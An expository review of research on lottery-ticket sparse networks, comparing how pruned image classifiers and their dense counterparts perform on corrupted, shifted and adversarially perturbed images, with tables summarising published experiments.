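# Robustness of winning lottery tickets under distribution shift and adversarial attack

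## What is a winning ticket, and what would make one robust?

Neural networks usually have far more weights, the numbers that training adjusts, than their task requires. Pruning removes some of them, normally after training, to save storage, energy and computing time. Engineers can often delete 90% of an image classifier's weights, retrain the rest for a while, and lose no accuracy. But until 2018, researchers usually found that pruned networks learned slowly when trained from scratch and ended up less accurate than the originals.

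In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) traced the trouble to the initial weights. They proposed that a dense (unpruned) network with random initial weights contains a sparse subnetwork that, when trained alone from those same weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, on the idea that its initial weights were a lucky draw.

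"Test accuracy" here means accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images, also called clean accuracy. The definition does not cover photographs taken in fog, tissue slides from a hospital that contributed no training data, or images altered to fool the classifier. A ticket and its dense network may both score 92% and still fail on different images, so equal clean accuracy does not determine how either will perform on such images.

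### The hypothesis in symbols

A dense network with weights θ, initialized at θ₀, outputs f(x; θ) on an image x. A mask m has a zero or a one for each weight. The entrywise product m⊙θ₀ sets the removed weights to zero and leaves the others at their initial values. The dense network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a. The subnetwork, trained from m⊙θ₀ with m held fixed, reaches its own lowest validation loss at step j′ with test accuracy a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask with far fewer ones than there are weights in θ gives j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a.

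Later definitions allow a small shortfall. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) defines the winning ticket as the sparsest candidate that stays within a preset margin of the dense network. The size of that margin is a judgment call. In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021) allowed 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 1.5 points on ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

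### Finding a ticket

The standard search, iterative magnitude pruning, is simple and slow:

1. Draw random weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Put every other weight back to its value in θ₀ and return to step 2.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights are left after n rounds: 51.2% after three, 32.8% after five, and about 10.7% after ten. Sparsity, the share removed, is then 89.3%. An eleventh round brings it above 90%, and at 160 epochs (passes through the training data) per round, Ma and colleagues put the total at 1,760 epochs. Frankle and Carbin's original paper uses "sparsity" for the share of weights *kept*, so their 25% is 75% in the now common usage.

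On LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, tickets learned fastest with about 21% of the weights left, reaching their lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network. Their accuracy peaked with 13.5% left, at a little over 0.3 percentage points above the dense network's, and fell back to the dense network's level only at 3.6%. Frankle and Carbin then kept the masks but drew new random weights. These reinitialized tickets became less accurate than the dense network once 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for tickets that kept their original initial weights, so the mask alone could not explain the success.

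In two deeper convolutional image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, the search found winning tickets only with a lower learning rate than usual or a gradual warmup. The lasting fix was weight rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at an early training step k instead of to θ₀. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used rewinding to find ResNet-50 subnetworks at 80% sparsity that matched the dense network on ImageNet when restarted from epoch 6 of 90.

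The follow-up paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), offered an explanation based on training two copies of the same subnetwork on differently ordered data and measuring the error along the straight line between their final weights. Constant error along the line means that both copies settled in the same low-error region. At the extreme sparsities studied, subnetworks matched the dense network only when this happened, which for ResNet-50 began when the weights were reset to their values from around epoch 5. When reset to step 0, the ResNet-50 subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense network and barely above a random mask (73.1%) or a reinitialized ticket (73.4%).

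That group reserved "winning ticket" for subnetworks that start from θ₀ and called the rewound ones "matching". Usage has since loosened, and *One Loop, Two Gains* applies "winning ticket" to both. The looser sense is more practical because few subnetworks of large networks would qualify under the stricter one.

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) introduced a further variant, learning-rate rewinding. It leaves the surviving weights at their final trained values and resets only the learning-rate schedule, so that training resumes with large steps. Ordinary fine-tuning also keeps the final values but continues with small steps. Learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding in every setting tested, and produced a ResNet-50 that matched the dense network's accuracy with about 83% of its weights removed. The choice between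 the two rewinding methods may matter more for robustness than these accuracy results suggest, because a network made by learning-rate rewinding keeps what the dense network learned, possibly including its weaknesses, whereas a ticket rewound to early weights has to learn most of it again.

Work since 2025 has focused mostly on faster searches and better explanations. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes a method that took 7.9 minutes to find a ResNet-20 subnetwork at 99.3% sparsity with 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10; rewinding took 95.2 minutes and reached 68.3%. Neither subnetwork is a winning ticket, because the dense network reaches around 92%. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) found in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* that retraining often rebuilt the same learned feature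 in a different row of the weight matrix. In their toy networks, at least, a ticket preserves a family of features more than a particular set of connections.

### Strong tickets

A strong ticket is a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge-popup, an algorithm that freezes every weight at its random value, learns only a score for each one, and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. In a random Wide ResNet-50, edge-popup found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its ImageNet accuracy.

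*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reduced the required excess size from a polynomial to a logarithmic factor. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) points out that essentially all the subnetworks in the earlier proofs are roughly as large as the random network that contains them, so they are less sparse than the word "ticket" implies.

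### How test data can differ from training data

Synthetic corruption is the easiest distribution shift to produce. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, made by applying 15 artificial corruptions, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C is its small-image counterpart. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's corruptions.

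The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about robustness. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, two landmark image classifiers, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and corruption error fell from 100 to 76.7 on a scale that sets AlexNet at 100. But the relative score, which counts only the error that corruption adds, got worse, suggesting that robustness in itself had declined. A ticket could show the opposite pattern, losing fewer points than its dense network but still misclassifying more corrupted images. Scores also depend on the severity of the corruption. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only the harshest level, while the original benchmark averages all five, so two figures for "accuracy on CIFAR-10-C" may not be comparable.

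*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, with no artificial damage to the images. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2, but the ranking of models barely changed. Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was about 1.69 times accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, minus 72.7 points. Because that line was fitted to ordinary models, it gives a null expectation for tickets. If sparsity does no further harm, a ticket one point behind its dense network on the original test set should trail it by about 1.7 points on the new one.

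A change of domain is a larger shift. In *WILDS*, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), a tumor detector is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, and a wildlife classifier is tested on images from cameras that were not in its training data. The benchmark also covers shifts in the mix of groups, where average accuracy hides poor results on some groups. One model for satellite images got 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues warn that models can withstand image corruption and still fail when the dataset changes. Good results on CIFAR-10-C are therefore weak evidence that a model will work on slides from a new hospital.

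The last shift reverses a misleading correlation. In Colored MNIST, a task from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the network must sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each image is red or green, and during training the color matches the label 80% or 90% of the time. The digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time, because the designers flipped a quarter of the labels. At test time the color matches just 10% of the time. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training data but 17.1% on the test data, where random guessing would get 50%. A network given only gray images scored 73.0%.

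### Attacks and adversarial training

Corruptions don't depend on the model, but an attacker looks for the allowed change that most harms the model's predictions. An adversarial example is an input x′ altered slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies it. The limit ε caps how far any pixel may move from its value in the original image x, so ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, experiments on CIFAR-10 often set ε to 8/255, a change that people hardly notice.

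The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

L is the training loss and y is the correct label. The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel to increase the loss, and the attack moves each pixel by the full ε in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible attack, so a network that withstands it may well fail against a stronger attack.

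Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it repeats the step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attack takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the image back inside the ε limit after every step.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks that need no hand tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest point where the prediction changes, and one uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free attack because some defenses make gradients useless without making the model harder to fool.

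Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack can lower it but not raise it. A ticket's accuracy under PGD therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a dense network's accuracy under AutoAttack.

The most common defense is adversarial training, which solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

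In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates the solution. Earlier versions used FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes. For a sparse network, m⊙θ replaces θ, which requires a method for choosing the mask m.

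### Three experiments that share a name

Much of the disagreement over "robust tickets" comes from setting side by side experiments that answer different questions.

The simplest test of robustness uses a finished ticket. Researchers find the mask and train the weights on clean data, freeze both, and change only the test set. This measures how well one particular trained model performs on inputs that differ from its training data.

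Another option is to keep the mask m and retrain the network on shifted data, usually from the initial or early weights. If this succeeds, the pattern of connections suits the new data too. The original trained ticket might still have performed poorly on that data, since only the retrained network was trained on it.

Researchers can also search for the mask with robustness as a goal, for instance by pruning during adversarial training or by choosing m to lower the min-max loss. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* mentions early work of this sort that produced sparse, robust networks. A good result proves that such a subnetwork exists, but it is not evidence that ordinary magnitude pruning would find one.

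Every definition of a winning ticket compares it with a dense network, and a badly trained dense network makes the ticket look better than it is. Ma and colleagues showed this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. After 78 epochs the dense network scored 88.0% and the ticket 87.1%, close enough to call a match. After 160 epochs the figures were 89.6% and 87.4%, and at a normal learning rate the dense network reached 92.3%. Under their strictest definition, which requires the ticket to match a well-trained dense network, they found no winning tickets.

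Comparing a ticket with a random mask of equal sparsity shows whether the search achieved anything. Frankle and colleagues found that random masks matched the dense VGG-16 until only 16.8% of the weights were left, so a VGG-16 ticket at 80% sparsity has not yet done better than a random mask. For ResNet-20, random masks stopped matching the dense network much earlier, with about 80% of the weights left. Reinitializing the ticket keeps the mask but changes the starting weights, which tests whether those weights matter. A dense network with narrower layers and the same number of weights as the ticket tests whether sparsity matters beyond making the network smaller.

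| Baseline | Testing a finished ticket | Retraining the mask on shifted data | Searching for a robust mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | Train it well on the clean data; use the same shifted test set | Train it on the shifted data | Give it the same adversarial training or data augmentation |
| Random mask | Match the ticket's sparsity; train on clean data | Match the sparsity; train on the shifted data | Match the sparsity; use the same robust training |
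| Reinitialized ticket | Needed if the claim concerns the starting weights | Needed to tell whether the mask or the weights carry over | Needed if the claim concerns the starting weights |
| Small dense network | Match the number of weights | Match the number; train on the shifted data | Match the number; use the same robust training |
| Another ticket | None | A ticket found on the shifted data itself | An ordinary ticket with the same robust training |

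*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in pretrained language models, a large enough random subset of parameters suffices for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This result concerns further training of a model that already works, so it doesn't overturn the older image results. But it does make a language-model ticket hard to interpret unless someone has also tried a random mask of the same size.

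## Does a ticket that matches clean accuracy also match on corrupted and shifted images?

At 50% sparsity, a sparse network that matches its dense network on clean images often matches it on corrupted ones too. At 80% and above, a sparse network can stay within half a point of its dense network on clean images and still lose one to three points on corrupted ones, with the largest losses on images with added noise. The loss depends heavily on the architecture, and a few sparse networks have lost nothing. The first two large experiments, from 2019 and 2021, used ordinary pruned networks, and experiments on tickets followed in 2022 and 2026.

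### Noise does most of the damage

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 while training it on ImageNet. They used gradual magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights in steps during a single training run and lets a removed weight return if later updates make it large again. The method never resets the surviving weights, so these networks are not tickets. They trained the networks on clean images only, then measured accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaging over the severity levels of each corruption.

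They list results for twelve corruptions, three of which are kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). Averaging their figures within each group gives:

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Three noise corruptions | Nine other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | 43.8% | 52.9% |
| 70% | 75.02% | 39.9% | 50.8% |
| 90% | 72.60% | 29.7% | 47.8% |

Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, did the most harm. Accuracy on it fell from 42.23% to 25.29% at 90% sparsity, a relative loss of 40%. In their text, Hooker and colleagues attribute the 40% loss to shot noise, but the figures in their table give a 30% loss for shot noise. Brightness changes and elastic distortion did the least harm, with relative losses of 7.7% and 7.5%.

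Clean accuracy also fell by 4.08 points at 90% sparsity, a relative drop of 5.3%, which accounts for much of the loss on brightened images. Across corruptions other than noise, the average loss was 5.1 points, only about a point more than on clean images. On noisy images, it was 14.2 points.

The 70% network is a fairer test because its clean accuracy was only 1.66 points below the dense network's, just outside the 1.5-point margin that Ma and colleagues allowed on ImageNet. It trailed the dense network by 2.0 points on the nine other corruptions and by 3.9 on noise. A network that nearly matches on clean images can also nearly match on blur, fog and compression while falling further behind on noise.

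Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that its designers selected because classifiers get them wrong. Pruning to 90% sparsity lowered accuracy from 0.89% to 0.36%. That is a 60% relative drop but a difference of only about 40 photographs, so it is weak evidence that pruning harms robustness.

### How far is it safe to prune?

An engineer who can measure only clean accuracy will usually prune until it starts to drop. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked whether that stopping point would be safe for other data. They defined a network's prune potential on a distribution D as the highest sparsity at which its error stays within a margin δ of the dense network's:

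P(D) = the largest sparsity for which error_D(sparse) − error_D(dense) ≤ δ

"Lost in Pruning" defines a network's prune potential as the largest fraction of weights that can be removed while keeping accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the unpruned network's. If the prune potential is 85% on clean images and 60% on foggy ones, removing 85% of the weights keeps accuracy within that margin on clean images but lowers it by more than 0.5 points on foggy ones.

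Their second measure, excess error, is the additional error that a network makes when the data change from the training distribution D to another distribution D′:

e = error_D′ − error_D

Comparing a sparse network's excess error with the dense network's separates the error caused by corruption from any loss already present on clean images. In Hooker and colleagues' results, the dense ResNet-50 had an excess error of 26.06 points across the twelve corruptions, and the 90% sparse one had 29.31. Pruning to 90% sparsity thus added 3.25 points to this error, while pruning to 70% added only 0.84.

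Liebenwein and colleagues pruned each trained network over many rounds, retraining it with learning-rate rewinding after each round. They tested at severity 3 of 5 and computed the potential separately for each corruption. The table gives their results for magnitude pruning of individual weights, with CIFAR-10 networks in the first three rows and ImageNet networks in the last two.

| Network | Potential on clean images | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
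|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% | 0% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.6% | 76.8% | 0% |

The differences look larger when expressed as weights kept. ResNet-20 matched its dense network on clean images with 15.1% of its weights, but needed 33.3% to match it on the average corruption. VGG16 went from 2.0% to 19.1%, while WRN16-8, a shallow network with very wide layers, went from 2.0% to 4.3%. VGG16 and WRN16-8 had the same potential on clean images, so clean accuracy could not have shown that WRN16-8 would handle corruption much better.

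The zeros in the last column mean that every amount of pruning tested lowered accuracy by more than half a point on at least one corruption. For ResNet-20, the corruptions responsible were again Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, while JPEG compression produced almost the same curve as clean images. A zero can reflect a small loss, because a loss of 0.6 points counts the same as a loss of 20. Excess error is a better measure of how large the loss is. For ResNet-20, pruning individual weights raised it by up to about 2 points, and pruning whole filters (the small pattern detectors that make up a convolutional layer) raised it by up to about 3. For WRN16-8 and ResNet-101, excess error barely rose with sparsity.

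The half-point margin is also arbitrary. Liebenwein and colleagues tried margins from 0 to 5 points on ResNet-20. Larger margins necessarily raised the potentials, but the potentials still differed widely between corruptions.

#### Adding corruptions to the training data

Liebenwein and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with eight of the corruptions included in both the original training and the retraining. The dense network was trained with the same corruptions, so the comparison remained fair. On corruptions left out of both networks' training, ResNet-20's average potential rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, and its worst case rose from 0% to 72.6%. VGG16 reached 97.0% on average and 96.8% at worst.

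These are large improvements, but the test corruptions closely resembled the training ones. The training set included impulse noise, shot noise, motion blur and zoom blur, and the test set included Gaussian noise, defocus blur and glass blur. Liebenwein and colleagues suspected that the losses would return under a different kind of shift.

The improvement also did not extend to every pruning method. When pruning removed whole filters by size, training with corruptions lowered ResNet-20's average potential on unseen corruptions from 55.3% to 34.4%, and VGG16's from 66.3% to 41.5%. One plausible reason is that a network trained to handle many corruptions needs more of its filters. Filter pruning matters in practice because ordinary hardware gains little speed when scattered individual weights are set to zero.

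They advised not pruning if unexpected shifts may occur, pruning moderately with partial knowledge of the shifts, and pruning fully only when the training data can cover them. The first part seems too strict for a network like WRN16-8, which lost almost nothing, but it is reasonable for a network that has been tested only on clean images.

### Do actual tickets do better?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared tickets with dense networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using tens of pruning methods and four kinds of measure besides clean accuracy:

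- accuracy under distribution shift
- uncertainty, meaning how well a network's confidence reflects its chance of being right
- interpretability
- the geometry of the loss landscape, meaning how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values

At a suitable sparsity, tickets matched or beat their dense networks on all four. Pruning most affected uncertainty and robustness to certain distribution shifts. Chen and colleagues recommended using a sparse subnetwork of a large network rather than a small dense network with a similar number of weights.

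This finding and that of *Lost in Pruning* can both be true. Chen and colleagues claim that some sparsity exists at which a ticket passes every test, while Liebenwein and colleagues claim that the highest sparsity that passes on clean images is often too high for corrupted ones. WRN16-8 pruned to 90% satisfies both claims. Finding a suitable sparsity is difficult in practice, and the range that Chen and colleagues give as an example, 20% to 99.08%, is too wide to guide the choice for a new network. Someone with only clean test data can't tell whether a given ticket is inside the safe range.

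*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. Kim trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, kept the largest weights, reset them to their initial values θ₀, and trained the resulting ticket for 200 epochs. The reset to θ₀ follows Frankle and Carbin's original definition, but the masks come from one round of pruning instead of many. The corruption figures below are averages over four corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, brightness and contrast) and over five dense networks and their tickets. The random masks keep the same number of weights as the tickets, spread over the whole network.

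| Sparsity | Ticket, clean | Ticket, corrupted | Random mask, clean | Random mask, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 94.62% | 65.71% | – | – |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% | 94.31% | 65.34% |
| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% | 93.56% | 62.95% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% | 92.41% | 61.52% |
| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% | 90.98% | 59.05% |

At 50% sparsity the ticket lost no accuracy on clean or corrupted images. At 80% it was 0.16 points behind on clean images, a match by almost any definition, but 1.57 points behind on corrupted ones. At 90% the gaps were 0.49 and 2.77 points. Accuracy on corrupted images fell while clean accuracy stayed nearly flat, much as in the older experiments on pruned networks.

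Half of the corruptions in that set are noise, which probably makes the loss look larger than it would in a balanced test. In separate runs at 80% sparsity, Kim used all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and the ticket lost 1.15 points on corrupted images and 0.14 on clean ones. The corrupted-image loss was smaller than on the noise-heavy set, but still about eight times the clean loss.

Other networks gave mixed results:

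- **ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, 80% sparsity.** The ticket was 0.07 points behind on clean images and 0.54 points *ahead* on corrupted ones.
- **WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10, 80% sparsity.** The ticket lost 1.17 points on clean images and 3.54 on corrupted ones. Despite its name, this network has only 1.47 million weights, and its layers are a quarter as wide as those of WRN16-8.
- **ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 50% sparsity.** The losses were 0.64 points on clean images and 1.40 on images with Gaussian noise.
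- **Pretrained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 50% sparsity.** A ConvNeXt-Tiny ticket gained 0.45 points on clean images and 0.68 with Gaussian noise. A ticket from ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, lost 0.28 and 0.69.

Kim ran three to five dense networks per setting and presents the results as descriptive, without formal tests of equivalence, so differences of half a point in either direction are weak evidence. The losses in ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity and above are larger and grow steadily, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

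Almost all of these numbers come from artificially corrupted images. Liebenwein and colleagues also tested pruned networks on CIFAR-10.1 and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses and places, but their summary averages cover only corruptions. It is much less clear how a ticket compares with its dense network on slides from a new hospital.

#### Does the ticket's mask matter?

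A ticket with some special robustness should beat other sparse networks of the same size. Kim's runs with all 15 corruptions allow that comparison at 80% sparsity. The last column covers a separate test on clean images, described below.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 94.53% | 72.42% | 0% |
| Ticket | 94.39% | 71.27% | 8.47% |
| Reinitialized ticket | 94.33% | 71.18% | 8.87% |
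| Random mask, same sparsity in each layer | 94.34% | 70.79% | 8.58% |
| Random mask over the whole network | 93.70% | 70.58% | 9.98% |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 94.23% | 71.86% | 6.92% |

Drawing new initial weights for the ticket changed its accuracy on corrupted images by less than a tenth of a point, so the particular initial weights contributed almost nothing at this sparsity. The choice of individual connections also contributed little, since a random mask with the ticket's sparsity in each layer did as well on clean images and about half a point worse on corrupted ones. Most of the ticket's advantage over a fully random mask on clean images came from how it divided the remaining weights among the layers.

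A reinitialized copy does just as well, which weakens the case for calling these networks winning tickets. It also suggests that the corruption loss is not specific to tickets. Every sparse network in the table lost some accuracy on corrupted images, and the one that was simply pruned and fine-tuned lost the least. The loss is not inevitable, since other pruning and rewinding methods have produced sparse networks that are more accurate on corrupted images than their dense counterparts.

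### Equal accuracy, different answers

Hooker and colleagues trained 30 dense networks, and 30 pruned ones at each sparsity, to find the clean images on which pruning changes a network's prediction. For each test image, they compared the most common prediction among the dense networks with the most common one among the pruned networks. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning identified exemplar.

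On ImageNet, there were 1,819 such images at 30% sparsity and 5,136 (about 10% of the test set) at 90%. On CIFAR-10, where 90% sparsity reduced accuracy by only 0.39 points, there were 216 out of 10,000. Using groups of 30 networks was sensible because two single networks would disagree on many images just from randomness in training.

The precaution did not remove all of the random variation. Rounding the weights from 32 bits to 16, which changed average accuracy by 0.03 points, also produced 2,019 exemplars on ImageNet, more than pruning to 30% did. Many of these images are probably near ties, where a slight change in the vote changes the result. The count at 90% sparsity is well above 2,019, so pruning must account for many of the changes there.

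The affected images were hard to classify even without pruning. Dense networks classified 39.8% of the 90%-sparsity exemplars correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to inspect 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the exemplars and 9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59% of the exemplars and 40% of the other images, and said that labeling required choosing between very similar classes for 44% of the exemplars and 9% of the others. Blur, overlaid text and other image defects were about equally common in both groups.

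Pruning seems to affect rare and ambiguous cases first, which is a concern if those cases matter. But if a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that changes its answer from one to the other has not clearly become worse.

Accuracy on individual classes also changed. At 90% sparsity, the change for 637 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes differed significantly from the overall change in accuracy. At 30% sparsity, the number was 68, but chance alone would produce about 50 at the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used. Only the higher sparsities offer strong evidence that pruning affects classes unequally.

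#### Keeping the same confidence threshold

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only when its confidence is high enough, and send the other cases to a person. Kim asked what happens when a company replaces the dense network in such a system with a ticket and changes nothing else.

Kim set the threshold τ so that the dense network would send to review the roughly 10% of images in which it had the least confidence, and used the same τ for the ticket. A decision counted as changed if one network accepted an image automatically and the other sent it to review. In the settings with small accuracy gaps, tickets changed about 7% to 10% of decisions on clean images.

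Changing 8.5% of decisions is a lot when only about 10% of images go to review. If the ticket also sends 10% to review, then about 4.25% of images leave the review queue and another 4.25% enter it, which replaces over 40% of the original queue. Two unrelated queues of that size would differ on 18% of images.

A decision can change even when the predicted class doesn't. If τ is 0.80, a drop in confidence from 0.81 to 0.79 changes the decision. Kim proved that when two networks predict the same class for every image, any share of their decisions, from none to all, could still differ. To show this, Kim constructed a second network that copies every predicted class and places each confidence just above or below τ as required.

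For a particular pair of networks there is a more useful bound. Let c be the dense network's confidence and c′ the ticket's. For any positive number ε:

share of decisions changed ≤ P(|c − τ| ≤ ε) + P(|c′ − c| > ε)

An image crosses the confidence threshold τ only if its confidence was originally near τ or changed a lot. If a system has many images near τ, even slight retraining can therefore move many of them across it.

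Changed decisions need not be harmful. The ticket may send an image to review that the dense network would have accepted, which adds work but may catch an error, or accept an image that would have gone to review, which saves work but may let an error through. Kim's rate counts both kinds of change together and does not measure whether the new decisions are better. The ConvNeXt-Tiny ticket was more accurate than its dense network on both clean and noisy images, yet it changed 9.69% of decisions. A company could also choose a new threshold for the ticket, but it would then have to recheck the review workload and the error rate.

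Sparsity may not be the cause of these changes. Retraining the dense network from new random weights would also change many decisions, and Kim acknowledges that the experiments lack this control. In a companion set of runs at 80% sparsity, Kim pruned the trained dense ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it briefly at a low learning rate instead of resetting its weights. This network changed 3.68% of decisions, while the ticket in the same runs changed 8.54%, at nearly identical clean accuracy. Most of the ticket's changes therefore probably come from training again from the start, though this evidence is indirect.

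In 2021, Liebenwein and colleagues also found that pruned networks that kept the original dense network's trained weights agreed with it on noisy images more often than a separately trained dense network did. The pruned networks also relied on parts of the image similar to those the original network used. Given only the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the original network, they still classified the images confidently, while the separately trained network did not.

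But behaving like the dense network did not protect accuracy on corrupted images. In Kim's companion runs, the fine-tuned network changed less than half as many decisions as the ticket but lost slightly more accuracy under corruption (1.19 points against 0.92). From a pool of trained sparse networks, Kim also chose the one that behaved most like the dense network on validation data. At 80% sparsity, the networks chosen this way averaged 63.77% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 64.14% for the ordinary tickets.

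## Can pruning make a network more robust to image corruption?

Some sparse networks classify corrupted images better than their dense counterparts, usually by less than three percentage points. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) found such gains in several architectures in *A Winning Hand*. They attributed the robustness losses in earlier work to unsuitable pruning methods and to networks that were too small to prune. But their most reliable method requires training for about 13 times as long as the dense network, which may explain part of its advantage.

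The CARD hypothesis, named after "compact, accurate and robust deep neural networks", holds that if a network has enough spare weights, a suitable compression method can produce a smaller one that roughly matches or exceeds the accuracy and robustness of the same network trained without compression. Compression here means pruning, with the option of also restricting each weight to one of two values. The hypothesis doesn't specify how many spare weights are enough or which methods are suitable, so no single failure can refute it. It is more useful to ask which methods work and on how large a network.

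### Six pruning methods

Diffenderfer and colleagues took five architectures in the VGG and ResNet styles and pruned each to 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity with six methods. They repeated every combination five times, which makes 750 sparse networks. All of them learned from clean CIFAR-10 images and then faced the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The methods fall into three families:

- **Conventional pruning.** Fine-tuning trains the network for 160 epochs, removes all the unwanted weights at once, and trains for 40 more epochs at a low learning rate. Gradual magnitude pruning is the method that Hooker and colleagues used.
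- **Rewinding.** Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding each remove 20% of the surviving weights per round, so reaching 95% sparsity takes 13 rounds.
- **Pruning at initialization.** Edge-popup and biprop search a random network for a strong ticket.

### How edge-popup and biprop choose a mask

Edge-popup keeps the weights with the highest scores. Take a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v. After each batch of images, Ramanujan and colleagues update its score s as follows:

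s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z

Here α is the learning rate, L is the loss, I is the total input to neuron v, and Z is the output of neuron u. The connection adds w · Z to the input of neuron v, or would add it if the connection had not been removed. The score rises if that contribution would lower the loss. Because the algorithm also calculates this for removed connections, they can return to the network if their scores rise.

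The rule relies on an approximation. A mask entry jumps from zero to one when its score enters the top group and is otherwise constant, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup instead passes the gradient straight through to the score. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one connection into a neuron replaces another, the loss on the current batch falls if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best mask.

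Biprop, from *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2021), learns scores in a similar way but also reduces the weights to two values. It replaces each surviving weight with its sign multiplied by the average absolute value of the surviving weights in that layer. If a layer keeps the weights 0.2, −0.4 and 0.6, they become 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4. For a fixed mask, this keeps the new weights as close as possible to the originals. The algorithm computes the loss with the two-valued weights, so the scores adapt to the replacement.

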